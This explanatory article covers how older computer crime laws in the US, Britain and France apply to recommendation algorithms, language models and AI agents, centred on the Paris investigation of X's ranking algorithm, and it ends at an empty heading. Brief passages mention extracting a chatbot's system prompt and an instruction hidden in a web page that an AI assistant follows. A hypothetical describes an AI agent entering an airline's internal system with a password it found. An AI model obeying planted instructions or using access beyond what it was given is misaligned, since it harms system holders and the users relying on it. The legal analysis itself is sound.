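# Applying computer crime laws written before modern AI to algorithms and AI models

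## What do computer crime laws forbid, and why are they being applied to AI?

Computer crime laws punish people who break into computer systems, tamper with them or use them to commit fraud. Legislatures passed most of these laws between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s and have since raised the penalties more often than they have rethought the wording. The main federal statute in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Britain has the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and France's provisions are in a chapter of its Criminal Code that begins at article 323-1. The Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty signed in Budapest in 2001, requires member states to criminalise much the same conduct. Since about 2025 prosecutors and companies have invoked these laws against recommendation algorithms, language models and AI agents, none of which the drafters had in mind.

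Legislators first passed computer crime laws because older offences fitted computers badly. In the early 1980s, according to The IT Law Wiki, US investigators could use the wire and mail fraud statutes against some computer crime but had no law aimed at the rest. Congress put its first computer offences into a general crime bill in 1984 and rewrote them as the CFAA two years later. In Britain, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used someone else's password to get into Prestel, British Telecom's early online service, and prosecutors charged them with forgery. The House of Lords threw the case out in 1988 because typing a password is not making a false document. Parliament responded with the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, whose long title gives its aim as "securing computer material against unauthorised access or modification". France had already legislated. Under the French Parliament's *Loi n°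 88-19 du 5 janvier 1988 relative à la fraude informatique* (1988), a person who merely entered a system without right risked between two months and a year in prison and a fine of at most 50,000 francs, about €7,600.

### Entering, interfering, defrauding

Computer crime offences fall into three groups: entering a system without permission, interfering with data or with the way a system works, and using a computer to commit fraud. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) sets out all three, and every offence in its articles 2 to 8 requires that the person act intentionally and "without right".

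- Article 2 covers access to all or part of a computer system. A state may narrow it, for example by requiring that the intruder get past a security measure.
- Article 3 covers the interception of non-public transmissions.
- Article 4 covers damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data. A state may limit it to cases of serious harm.
- Article 5 covers the "serious hindering" of a system's functioning by feeding in, changing or deleting data.
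- Article 6 covers making, selling or holding tools and passwords meant for those offences, with an exception for authorised testing.
- Article 7 covers computer forgery, which means producing inauthentic data so that people will rely on them for legal purposes.
- Article 8 covers computer fraud, which means causing someone to lose property by tampering with data or a system, with the dishonest aim of an economic gain.

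The CFAA is older and less tidy. Berris (2020), a lawyer at the research service of the US Congress, counted seven categories of conduct that it prohibits and warned that the label "anti-hacking law" is too narrow. Three of the seven matter for AI, and they are quoted here from govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the government's edition of the federal criminal code. Section 1030(a)(2) applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Section 1030(a)(4) applies to anyone who gains such access "knowingly and with intent to defraud", furthers the fraud by doing so, and obtains something of value. If the only thing obtained is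 use of the computer, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year.

Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage, which the Act defines broadly. A person causes damage by impairing the "integrity" of a computer system, a program or any stored information, or by making any of these less available. Paragraph (B) punishes a person who enters without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, and paragraph (C) one who enters without authorisation and causes both damage and loss. Paragraph (A) instead applies to a person who knowingly "causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. The prosecutor does not have to prove an unauthorised entry, so a user with a valid account can commit this offence, as can someone who sends a harmful file and never logs in.

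The French offences protect an "automated data processing system", a term Parliament deliberately left undefined. Raschel's *Droit pénal spécial*, a French university course, explains that judges read the term as widely as they can, to include machines, programs and networks such as the one behind bank cards. Article 323-1 punishes fraudulently entering or remaining in all or part of such a system. The offence of remaining covers someone who got in lawfully or by accident and then stayed, like the new recruit who kept using a firm's databases after his trial period ended. Article 323-2 punishes hindering or distorting ("entraver ou fausser") the operation of a system. Article 323-3 punishes fraudulently introducing data into a system, or fraudulently extracting, holding, copying, transmitting, deleting or altering the data in it.

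Article 323-2 does not contain the adverb "frauduleusement" (fraudulently), which appears in articles 323-1 and 323-3, as the text in the Council of Europe's *Code pénal* shows. For Raschel, the adverb expresses respect for the wishes of the system holder, the person or company entitled to control the system and decide who may use or change it. Without it, article 323-2 requires only an intentional, positive act that hinders or distorts, regardless of the offender's motive or right of access. The French verb "fausser" (to distort) also goes further than the treaty. A person who makes a system give false results while it still runs quickly and without interruption has distorted it without hindering it, let alone seriously. However, Raschel also describes a protected system as a controlled one that nobody may modify without authorisation, so his definition makes the holder's permission relevant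 again.

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Section 3 makes it an offence to do any unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" if the person knows the act is unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer's operation, block access to programs or data, or impair "the reliability of any such data", or is reckless about doing so. The impairment can be temporary, and causing someone or something else to carry out the act also counts. Like paragraph (A) of the American damage offence, section 3 does not require entry into a computer.

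The penalties are heavy for non-violent crime, and France's have grown fastest. The latest increase raised the maximum prison term under article 323-1 from two years to three, according to the French Ministry of Justice's circular to prosecutors, *Présentation des dispositions de la loi n°2023-22 du 24 janvier 2023* (2023). The table gives the maximum for a first conviction; US and British courts may also impose a fine.

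| Offence | Basic maximum | Higher maximum |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | 1 year | 5 years if done for commercial gain, in furtherance of another crime or civil wrong, or for information worth over $5,000 |
| CFAA (a)(4), fraud | 5 years | None for a first conviction |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | 1 year | 10 years for a listed harm, 20 for serious injury, life for a death |
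| Article 323-1, entering or remaining | 3 years and €100,000 | 5 years and €150,000 if data or the system's operation change as a result; 7 years and €300,000 for state systems holding personal data |
| Articles 323-2 and 323-3 | 5 years and €150,000 | 7 years and €300,000 for state systems holding personal data |
| UK section 1, unauthorised access | 2 years | None |
| UK section 3, impairment | 10 years | 14 years or life under section 3ZA, for acts that cause or risk serious damage |

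The CFAA's listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers. In France, any of the three offences carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a €300,000 fine if an organised group commits it or if it exposes someone to an immediate risk of death or permanent injury.

### The police sergeant and the gate

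Nearly all of this depends on authorisation, a word the CFAA does not define. For years US appeals courts disagreed about whether someone with permission to use a computer could violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, among others, held that they could, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth disagreed. The Supreme Court took up the question in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant with a valid login to a database of licence plates. His department allowed searches only for police work, and he ran one for money. Prosecutors won a conviction under section 1030(a)(2), arguing that he had exceeded his authorised access.

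The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) describes the argument in the case, much of which concerned the word "so". Under the Act, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in that manner or in those circumstances", which would have covered breaches of any condition that an employer or website attached to use. Van Buren took it to mean "by using a computer that he may use", and the Court agreed with him by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion described "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it. Purpose is irrelevant under this gates test, so a user who may open folder Y commits no offence under this provision by opening it for a bad reason, while a user who may not open folder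 X commits one by getting into it.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, drew on property law. A person with permission to cross a field for one purpose trespasses if he uses it for another, and Thomas saw no reason to treat computers differently. His reading has support in France. In September 2025 the country's highest criminal court considered the case of a network administrator whose job gave him general access to a company's email, and who read other people's messages for reasons unrelated to his work. According to Raschel, this counts as fraudulently remaining in a computer system under article 323-1. Under the American approach, the administrator's access would count as authorized because he could already open the mailboxes.

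Barrett did not settle how a system holder closes a gate. The Court declined in footnote 8 to decide whether only technical barriers count, or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" count too. The Congressional Research Service sees several ways to read the footnote. One is that a written rule can close off an area but cannot restrict the purposes for which people use it. An employee who plays solitaire against a policy of business use only would then not be liable, but one who opens a games folder that the policy puts off limits could be, even if the folder had no password. Another is that technical barriers mainly determine what is off limits, and written rules help show what the barriers mean. Earlier rulings that a company can withdraw permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter may also still stand under the footnote.

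Commentators lean towards the technical reading but are not certain of it. An analysis on Lawfare, a legal commentary site, describes the statute as "all about gates", so breaking a promise online is not a crime, but concedes that the Court did not clearly explain what closes a gate. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* predicts that courts will read the metaphor narrowly, and reports that advisers to journalists and academic researchers still worry about terms of service. This uncertainty matters a great deal for AI, because many of the restraints on AI systems are written in ordinary language.

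Under strict construction, judges read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, because people should be able to tell in advance what the law punishes. US courts call this the rule of lenity. Article 111-4 of the French Criminal Code requires criminal law to be interpreted strictly, and French judges rely on it mainly to refuse to extend an offence by analogy. In the US, the rule also applies in private lawsuits. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the appeals court reasoned that the CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so its ambiguities count against liability in both.

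### Recommendation algorithms, language models, agents

A recommendation algorithm chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. A typical one gathers a few thousand candidate posts, and a trained model estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each one. The algorithm multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by score. Suppose a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and the weights are 1 and 10. It scores 0.1 plus 0.2, or 0.3. If an engineer doubles the weight on replies, the same post scores 0.5, and posts that draw replies by starting arguments rise in everybody's feed. The engineer has made this change without breaking into anything or altering any user's data, and people outside the company can't easily detect it.

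A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and to refuse some of them. A company that builds a product on such a model, called the operator, steers it mainly with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. A bank might tell its assistant to discuss only the bank's products and to keep the instructions confidential. The model takes in those instructions and the customer's message as one continuous text. Training makes it likely to give the operator's instructions priority, but no technical barrier separates them from the customer's message. A password check gives the same answer every time, whereas a model that refuses a request may grant it when the user rephrases. Lawyers who want to call a system prompt a gate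 must account for that difference.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, instead of only answering questions. In most agents, a language model proposes a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes how this works in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks Comet's assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for navigating the site, and the user's own browser sends the requests to the shop. Amazon sued Perplexity over this arrangement under the CFAA and its broader Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

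### Why reach for a hacking law?

The most obvious reason for applying computer crime laws to AI is that they already exist. New legislation takes years to pass and cannot punish conduct that came before it. The old definitions are also broad enough to cover AI systems. The Budapest Convention defines a computer system as any device that processes data automatically under the control of a program, which clearly includes a server that ranks posts or runs a language model. Disputes about AI therefore tend to be about access, authorisation and intent, rather than whether the system is a computer.

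A hacking charge also gives French prosecutors wider investigative powers. In 2023 the Ministry of Justice told them that raising the penalty for simple unauthorised entry to three years in prison had opened every investigative measure reserved for offences at that level. Raschel adds that the increase allows pre-trial detention. For organised attacks on data processing systems, investigators may also use special techniques, including infiltration and the remote capture of computer data. A regulator examining a ranking system usually has to ask the company for documents, whereas an investigating magistrate can have them seized and may learn from them whether anyone committed an offence at all.

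Companies in the US also have reason to use the CFAA because it lets them sue. Under Section 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can seek compensation and an injunction, provided that the case involves one of five listed harms, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an incident and assessing the damage, so a firm can often reach the threshold with its engineers' time. It must sue within two years, and it cannot sue over the negligent design of software, so the CFAA offers no remedy for an AI product that is merely careless. The injunction often matters more than compensation, because a court can order a rival's product off a website long before any trial.

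### When there is no outsider

All of these laws are written for cases in which an outsider acts against a system's holder. Barrett's opinion, as quoted on SCOTUSblog, says the "without authorization" clause targets "so-called outside hackers". Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Perplexity's lawyers argued Congress had "breaking and entering" in mind. In AI cases, it is often hard to identify such an outsider.

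Sometimes the accused is the company that controls the system. French investigators are looking into whether the social network X committed an offence by altering its own recommendation algorithm. Such a charge is difficult under most of the statutes, because a company that decides what is authorised can hardly act without authorisation. Article 323-2 of the French penal code is the obvious provision to try, because it does not include the word "fraudulently".

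Authorised users raise a different problem. Someone with a valid account who talks a chatbot into revealing its system prompt has used the service through its ordinary interface. Prosecutors could try to prove that he bypassed an access restriction, but they would have to argue that an instruction to a model can count as one. They could instead rely on an offence of damage or impairment, for which having an account is no defence.

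Other people affect an AI system without connecting to it. For example, someone might hide an instruction in a web page, and weeks later a company's AI assistant might read the page for a customer and follow the instruction. The person who hid it has not accessed the company's computers in any ordinary sense, although an American prosecutor might say that he caused the transmission of a command, and a British prosecutor might say that he caused an act to be done. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it has not sent any data, because the car's own camera collected the data.

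Software acting alone is the hardest case for these statutes, because the mental states they require are those of a human being. Under the British Act, the offender has to know at the time that the access is unauthorised. The CFAA requires intentional access, and the French offences also require intent. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find the cheapest flight, and while searching it logs in to an airline's internal system with a password it has found. The user has never heard of that system, and the developer did not know the agent would access it. The agent itself cannot stand trial, and it fits poorly into any category in the CFAA's definition of a person, which lists individuals, firms, schools, governments and any "legal or other entity".

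## Can a platform commit a computer crime by changing its own recommendation algorithm?

Paris prosecutors are investigating the social network X, formerly Twitter, partly on the theory that it interfered with its own automated data processing system. The case has not reached trial. The nearest precedent is a 2020 ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, on a program that let pharmacists erase cash sales. The ruling mostly helps X, but it contains a condition about hiding things from other users, and the theory against X probably depends on that condition.

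### The investigation up to August 2026

On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports about X. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) identifies the author of one as Éric Bothorel, a member of the National Assembly from President Emmanuel Macron's party. Bothorel complained that X now showed a narrower range of voices, that the criteria behind recent changes to its algorithm were unclear, and that its owner, Elon Musk, had intervened personally. He argued that biased algorithms had probably distorted the functioning of an automated data processing system, which is the language of article 323-2. In the other report, a director of cybersecurity in the French public administration said that a major change to the algorithm had brought a surge of hateful content and aimed to skew democratic debate in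 France.

The Paris prosecutor's office spent six months on the reports before referring the case to the national gendarmerie on 9 July 2025. According to its press statement of 11 July, it had first made its own checks and drawn on contributions from French researchers and public institutions (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The investigation covered both the company and unnamed individuals for two offences, each as an organised group: altering the operation of an automated data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from such a system.

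Gendarmes searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026, with Europol present. By then the case had grown because prosecutors had received further reports about Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company xAI and offered on X. That day the Parquet de Paris (2026) summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the platform's managers at the time. It also called X employees as witnesses that week.

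The US government refused to help the French investigation. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged “complicity”* (Petrequin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs sent a two-page letter in the week before the interviews, accusing France of misusing its justice system to interfere with an American business. The Paris prosecutors' office replied that it knew of no such letter and that the French constitution guarantees the independence of the judiciary (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). The refusal matters because the people who know why X changed its ranking, and most of their records, are probably in the United States. A search in Paris can turn up only what X's French staff hold or can access.

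Neither Musk nor Yaccarino appeared on 20 April (Uren, *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, 2026). On 7 May the Parquet de Paris (2026) announced that it had opened a judicial investigation the day before, which put investigating judges in charge. It asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings Corp) under formal investigation, or *mise en examen*. French judges give this status to suspects during an inquiry. It is neither a charge for trial nor a conviction. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

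In early August, Godard (2026) relayed unconfirmed press reports in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* that French magistrates wanted to challenge X's legal status as a host. A host is not liable for the content it stores for others as long as it plays no active part in selecting or approving it. According to these reports, the magistrates wanted to treat X as co-author of its users' offences, which would allow heavier penalties and, in theory, blocking the site in France. At the end of the month, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris cybercrime section, was calling in a book due on 2 September for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. This suggests that the judges had not yet granted the prosecutors' request.

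### One count about ranking, eight about other things

The May announcement lists nine counts. News reports often run them together, so it is worth separating the one that concerns the recommendation algorithm.

| Count in May 2026 | When prosecutors first announced it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying the operation of a data processing system, as an organised group | July 2025, as "altering" its operation | The algorithm |
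| Fraudulently extracting data from such a system, as an organised group | July 2025 | Data |
| Complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors | February 2026 | Illegal content |
| Publishing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented | February 2026 | Illegal content, from Grok |
| Denying crimes against humanity | February 2026 | Illegal content, from Grok |
| Running a platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group | February 2026 | Users' dealings |
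| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | May 2026 | Data |
| Processing personal data without keeping them secure | May 2026 | Data |
| Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence | May 2026 | Data |

The Grok counts don't depend on a theory about computer systems. In November 2025 prosecutors began looking at French-language posts in which Grok claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. In January 2026 they began looking at sexual images that Grok was producing of real people, some of them minors. Hendrix points out that much of the evidence is public. Prosecutors have also told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone may have deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. A conviction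 of X over the images would not settle whether a company can be guilty of tampering with its own ranking system.

The count about illegal transactions belongs to the same chapter of the Criminal Code as the hacking offences, but it is a recent addition. The French Parliament's *Loi no 2023-22 du 24 janvier 2023* (2023) created article 323-3-2, which makes it an offence for an operator to knowingly let people trade in plainly illegal goods, content or services if it also admits only users who hide their identity or neglects certain legal duties. Raschel explains that Parliament had dark web markets in mind. In August 2025, after a French streamer died, the Parquet de Paris (2025) used its nationwide jurisdiction over cybercrime to invoke the article against the streaming site Kick. Parts of the computer crime chapter have thus become a general tool for dealing with platforms.

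Prosecutors have not publicly explained the data extraction count. Sultan and Hummel say it concerns whether X improperly extracted user data. The three counts that prosecutors added in May all concern personal data or private messages, so this part of the case may be shifting toward privacy.

The prosecutors' statements cite no article for the count concerning the algorithm, and the count's name has changed from "altération" to "falsification". Article 323-1 of the Criminal Code uses the words "altération du fonctionnement" for an alteration that makes an unlawful entry more serious. Teaching material from Université Paris-Saclay treats that alteration as unintended, because the article refers to one that results from the entry, and contrasts it with deliberate interference under article 323-2. Article 323-2 therefore remains the more likely basis for the count, and "falsification" is closer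 to its verb, "fausser".

### Distorted compared with what?

Nobody alleges that X hindered its system, which has kept ranking posts without interruption. Prosecutors have to show that someone distorted it, meaning that it gave different results from those it should have given. When an engineer doubles the weight on replies, the software applies the new weight correctly, so prosecutors would have to establish what the feed should have shown before they could call the new one distorted.

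Suppose a platform tells users it shows them the posts they are most likely to enjoy, and an engineer then multiplies the scores of one politician's posts by ten. A post that would have scored 0.3 now scores 3 and outranks nearly everything else. If the engineer did this behind the company's back, the system no longer does what its holder wants, and article 323-2 applies fairly easily. If the owner ordered the change without telling users, the system does what its holder wants but no longer matches what the company told its users. If the company announces the boost, it deceives nobody, and anyone who still calls the feed distorted is comparing it with some ideal of a neutral or pluralist feed.

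Bothorel's complaint about the range of voices leans towards that ideal. It is a weak basis for a criminal charge, because every ranking favours something and article 323-2 does not describe a proper one. Strict construction should stop judges from reading a standard of pluralism into a provision about data processing systems. Users' expectations are a more promising basis. They are partly a matter of fact, because we can look up what X told people about its feed, and they explain why secrecy would matter.

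The Cour de cassation considered the offence of distorting a system in a case about a computer virus. A magazine publisher and a software designer had ordered 65,000 copies of a floppy disk previewing an office program, to be sold with an issue of a computer magazine. A destructive virus called Frodo got into the program while a contractor was compressing the data on the original disk, and the copies infected many users' programs. Prosecutors charged two men with fraudulently introducing data and distorting the operation of data processing systems. The Paris appeal court acquitted them because it could not be sure how the virus had got onto the disk.

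The Cour de cassation (1996) overturned the acquittals and sent the case back because the appeal judges had not ordered inquiries they had identified as necessary, and had not answered the argument that the men's expertise with viruses showed fraudulent intent. The official summary of the ruling adds that a person attacks a data processing system by deliberately putting a virus into a client's software, or by failing to warn the client about a virus that got there by accident. The Court's own reasons do not include these propositions, so they carry less weight than some accounts of the case might suggest.

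The Frodo case still gives prosecutors some support. The contractors were entitled to handle the disk, so lawful access is no defence in itself, and the summary treats silence as a way of committing the offence. But Frodo infected magazine readers' computers, whereas X's ranking runs on X's own servers, and a phone that displays a skewed feed is working normally.

The wording of the offence has also changed since the men handled that disk in 1991. French law originally punished only people who distorted a system "intentionnellement et au mépris des droits d'autrui" (intentionally and in disregard of other people's rights). Article 323-2 no longer contains those words, so prosecutors can argue that they need not identify anyone whose rights X disregarded. X can answer that the offence has always concerned harm to someone else, and that removing those words did not create a general duty to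 run one's own system fairly.

Raschel notes that the Code's ordinary offence of destroying property applies only to property that belongs to another person, so people may smash their own windows. Article 323-2 has no such limit. Either Parliament wanted to cover the holders of systems as well, or it thought the limit too obvious to write down. The second explanation seems more natural to me in a chapter about intruders, but a court could accept either.

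### The pharmacists' cash sales

The case behind the 2020 ruling began with a complaint from the tax authorities in December 2010. The company Alliance software had designed a management program for pharmacies, and Alliadis had sold it. After entering a personal password, a pharmacist could erase cash sales from the records before the accounts closed, if they involved no prescription or third-party payment. By typing a command outside the program, the pharmacist could also delete the file that kept traces of the erasures.

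In January 2014, French prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into the supply of tools for attacking data processing systems, an offence under article 323-3-1, instead of pursuing the pharmacists. Supplying a tool is criminal under that article only if the tool serves to commit one of the offences in articles 323-1 to 323-3, so the case depended on whether a pharmacist who used the feature would be committing one of them. The investigating judge dropped the case in 2017, and the appeal judges in Poitiers agreed, because the buyer of the software owned the data.

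The tax authorities then argued before the Cour de cassation that the appeal judges had added a condition to the law, because article 323-3 does not require that the system belong to someone else or that the owner be unaware of the deletion. The court rejected the appeal in *Arrêt n°2790 du 7 janvier 2020 (18-84.755)* (2020). It held that the offences in articles 323-1 to 323-3 do not apply to a person who has the right to access and modify data and who deletes some of them "sans les dissimuler à d'éventuels autres utilisateurs du système" (without hiding the deletions from any other users of the system).

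X's lawyers can rely on the first half of that sentence alone, because X has every right to access and modify its own system. The Court also named all three articles, including the one about distorting a system. The ruling fits Raschel's definition of a protected system too, since X needs nobody's authorisation to modify its own. The same reasoning could defeat the data extraction count, because a company that copies data from its own database is using rights it already has.

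Prosecutors will rely on the second half. The Court would not have needed to mention hiding anything if it thought a holder could never commit these offences. On this view, someone with full rights over a system becomes liable by concealing a change from its other users. X's users cannot see the weights that order their feeds, and Bothorel complained partly about the secrecy of the changes.

The prosecutors' reading has some weaknesses. The Court described a person who does not commit the offences, but that does not mean everyone outside the description commits them. Strict construction also discourages judges from creating an offence from an exception. Finally, silence may not amount to concealment. Almost no company publishes every change to its software, so if silence were enough, routine engineering would be criminal.

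It is harder to decide who counts as another user. The pharmacist who erased a cash sale wanted to deceive the tax inspector, who could not see that the sale was gone. The Court did not treat this as concealment from a user, presumably because the inspector did not work with the system. It more likely had in mind colleagues or business partners who relied on the same records. X's account holders resemble those colleagues in some ways and the inspector in others. They log in every day and enter their own data, so the word "utilisateurs" literally fits them. But they have no access to the ranking data, and they do not use their feed as a record.

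The ruling also concerned deleted data. Erasing a cash sale leaves a false record, whereas a post that X pushes down the feed still exists, and readers can usually find it on its author's page. The judges did not discuss what "fausser" (to distort) means, because nobody had asked them to. A court could distinguish the X case by saying that the 2020 rule is about data and that distorting a system's operation raises separate questions, but it would have to explain why the judges listed article 323-2 along with the others.

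A narrow case therefore seems most likely to succeed. Prosecutors would need to show that X deliberately changed its algorithm on a known date, that the change contradicted something X was telling its users at the time, and that the people responsible hid it. A general finding that X's feed has moved to the right, even if well measured, would leave most of these elements unproved.

### Ten years for an organised group

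Since July 2025, prosecutors have classed the algorithm count as committed "en bande organisée" (as an organised group). French criminal law defines this as any group formed, or understanding reached, to prepare an offence, shown by at least one concrete act. In a company, prosecutors would presumably point to the managers and engineers who planned a change together.

The label doubles the maximum penalties under article 323-2, to ten years in prison and a €300,000 fine. French law multiplies maximum fines by five for companies, so X could be fined up to €1.5 million, which is not much for a business of its size. The prison term threatens Musk and Yaccarino personally. The label also lets investigators use the special techniques that French law reserves for organised crime.

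Until 2023 prosecutors could not have used the label against X, because it applied only to attacks on state systems that held personal data. *Amendement n° CL722* (Cubertafon, Lingemann and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing that limit because French companies were suffering badly from ransomware and investigators could not use their organised-crime powers when the victim was not a state body. The law of January 2023 removed the limit from both the Criminal Code and the Code of Criminal Procedure. Members of parliament had requested this power in order to protect companies. Two years later prosecutors were using it against a company, in a case where no holder of a system had complained.

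The provision is ordinarily used in very different cases. In December 2025, for example, police arrested a suspect born in 2003 over a cyberattack on the French interior ministry. According to the Parquet de Paris (2025), the maximum sentence was ten years, the same as for altering X's algorithm as an organised group.

### What X and the prosecutors answer

In July 2025 X called Bothorel's accusation of foreign interference "completely false" and accused prosecutors of distorting French law to serve a political agenda and restrict free speech. It said it had not complied with investigators' requests for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. It also objected to the researchers it said the authorities planned to bring in to examine the algorithm. After the search, X called the allegations baseless and Musk called the search a "political attack".

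These answers are mostly about the prosecutors' motives. X has a better argument in the 2020 ruling, and may be alluding to it when it complains that the investigation distorts French law. The free speech objection is separate, and X could still raise it if the French courts decided that a system's holder can be guilty of distorting it.

In reply, prosecutors have described their approach as constructive. They said in February that they wanted to ensure that X complied with French law, since it operates in France. In May they said that the case had begun with outside reports and aimed to protect victims of crime online and offline. Bothorel answered X more sharply, asking whether the company thought it was above French, European and even American law.

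The emphasis on compliance gives the critics some support. Prosecutors do not usually open a hacking case to make the suspect comply with the law in future. That is a regulator's aim, which fits the American letter's complaint that France was "wrongfully regulating through prosecution". But French investigators had a practical reason to proceed this way. X had refused to hand over its algorithm, and a criminal investigation let them search its offices. Uren thinks the outcome in Paris matters less because the European Union can also fine platforms under its Digital Services Act.

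The reported plan to strip X of its status as a host could also weaken the charge over its algorithm. To remove the legal protection that hosts have, magistrates would argue that X actively selects what people see, and the ranking algorithm would be their best evidence. But the more X resembles an editor choosing what to publish, the harder it is to argue that its choices distort a system. Prosecutors could make both arguments by claiming that X is an editor that conceals its choices, which would bring them back to the condition in the 2020 ruling.

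### TikTok and the same offence

The Parquet de Paris (2025) is now investigating TikTok as well as X on this theory. It announced the TikTok investigation on 4 November 2025 and gave the case to the Paris police's cybercrime brigade. One of the offences under investigation is altering the operation of an automated data processing system as an organised group, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors had used the same words for X in July. Another is providing a platform for illegal transactions.

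According to Reuters' *French court probes TikTok for algorithms pushing to suicide* (2025), the prosecutor Laure Beccuau was responding to a parliamentary committee's request for a criminal inquiry into whether TikTok endangered young users' lives. The committee's report criticised weak moderation, easy access for minors and an algorithm that could push vulnerable people towards suicide. In March 2026, the education ministry sent prosecutors its own report about excessive screen time and young people's mental health, according to Reuters' *French education ministry reports TikTok to Paris prosecutor* (2026).

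In the X case, the complainants alleged that someone had changed how the feed worked. The worry about TikTok is that its algorithm harms some users in normal operation, perhaps by showing people more of whatever holds their attention. If TikTok's engineers built it to do that, they have altered nothing, and the system has worked as its holder wanted from the start. Prosecutors would have to compare it with a standard for how a safe recommendation algorithm behaves. Legislators can write such a standard into product safety law or platform regulation, but article 323-2 does not contain one.

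The November announcement also cites a February 2025 report by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, which found a critical risk that TikTok could be used to manipulate public opinion, particularly around elections. Such manipulation fits the offence better if outsiders trick the algorithm into promoting their material. But TikTok would then be the victim, because the outsiders would be distorting its system against its wishes.

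## How could a court tell that a recommendation algorithm had been distorted?

Every ranking favours something, so a court can call a feed distorted only by comparing it with another feed, real or imagined. Lawyers could propose four baselines: the platform's public description of its ranking, how the feed used to work, a chronological feed, and what users had reason to expect.

### Four baselines

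The platform's own description is the easiest to use in court, because it is dated and the accused wrote it. X (2026) describes its default For You feed in a document published with the code. A model derived from Grok predicts 15 kinds of action, and the feed combines the predictions into the usual weighted score, with negative weights for actions like blocking an author. X also says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A secret rule multiplying one politician's scores by ten would be hard to reconcile with that sentence, although "most" allows for some remaining heuristics.

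X wrote that description more than a year after Bothorel complained to prosecutors, so prosecutors would need to find what X was telling users in 2024. One candidate is a March 2023 post by Musk, quoted in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Musk wrote that publishing the code would let anyone determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". He was promising openness, but he said nothing about how X would rank posts.

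An algorithm's earlier behaviour is a poor baseline unless someone can identify the date of the alleged distortion. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, so last month's feed is no more authentic than today's. Even with a known date, a court would have to choose what to measure. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares what happened after ranking changes that Facebook had announced with a statistical model of what would have happened without them. It found an immediate and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds, but the number of political posts barely changed.

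A chronological feed is simple to define, and X offers something close to it in its Following tab. But it favours people who post often, and nobody promised it to users of the default feed. In a simulation reported in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching everyone to a chronological feed cut retweets by 1.5 per user on average and spread users' attention more evenly among accounts they already retweeted. Like a change of weights, the switch helps some authors and hurts others.

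Users' expectations matter most under the 2020 pharmacy ruling, but they are the hardest to establish, since most people have only a vague idea of how a feed works. A criminal court could safely rely only on expectations that the platform itself had created, so it would have to look at the platform's public statements.

### What researchers have measured

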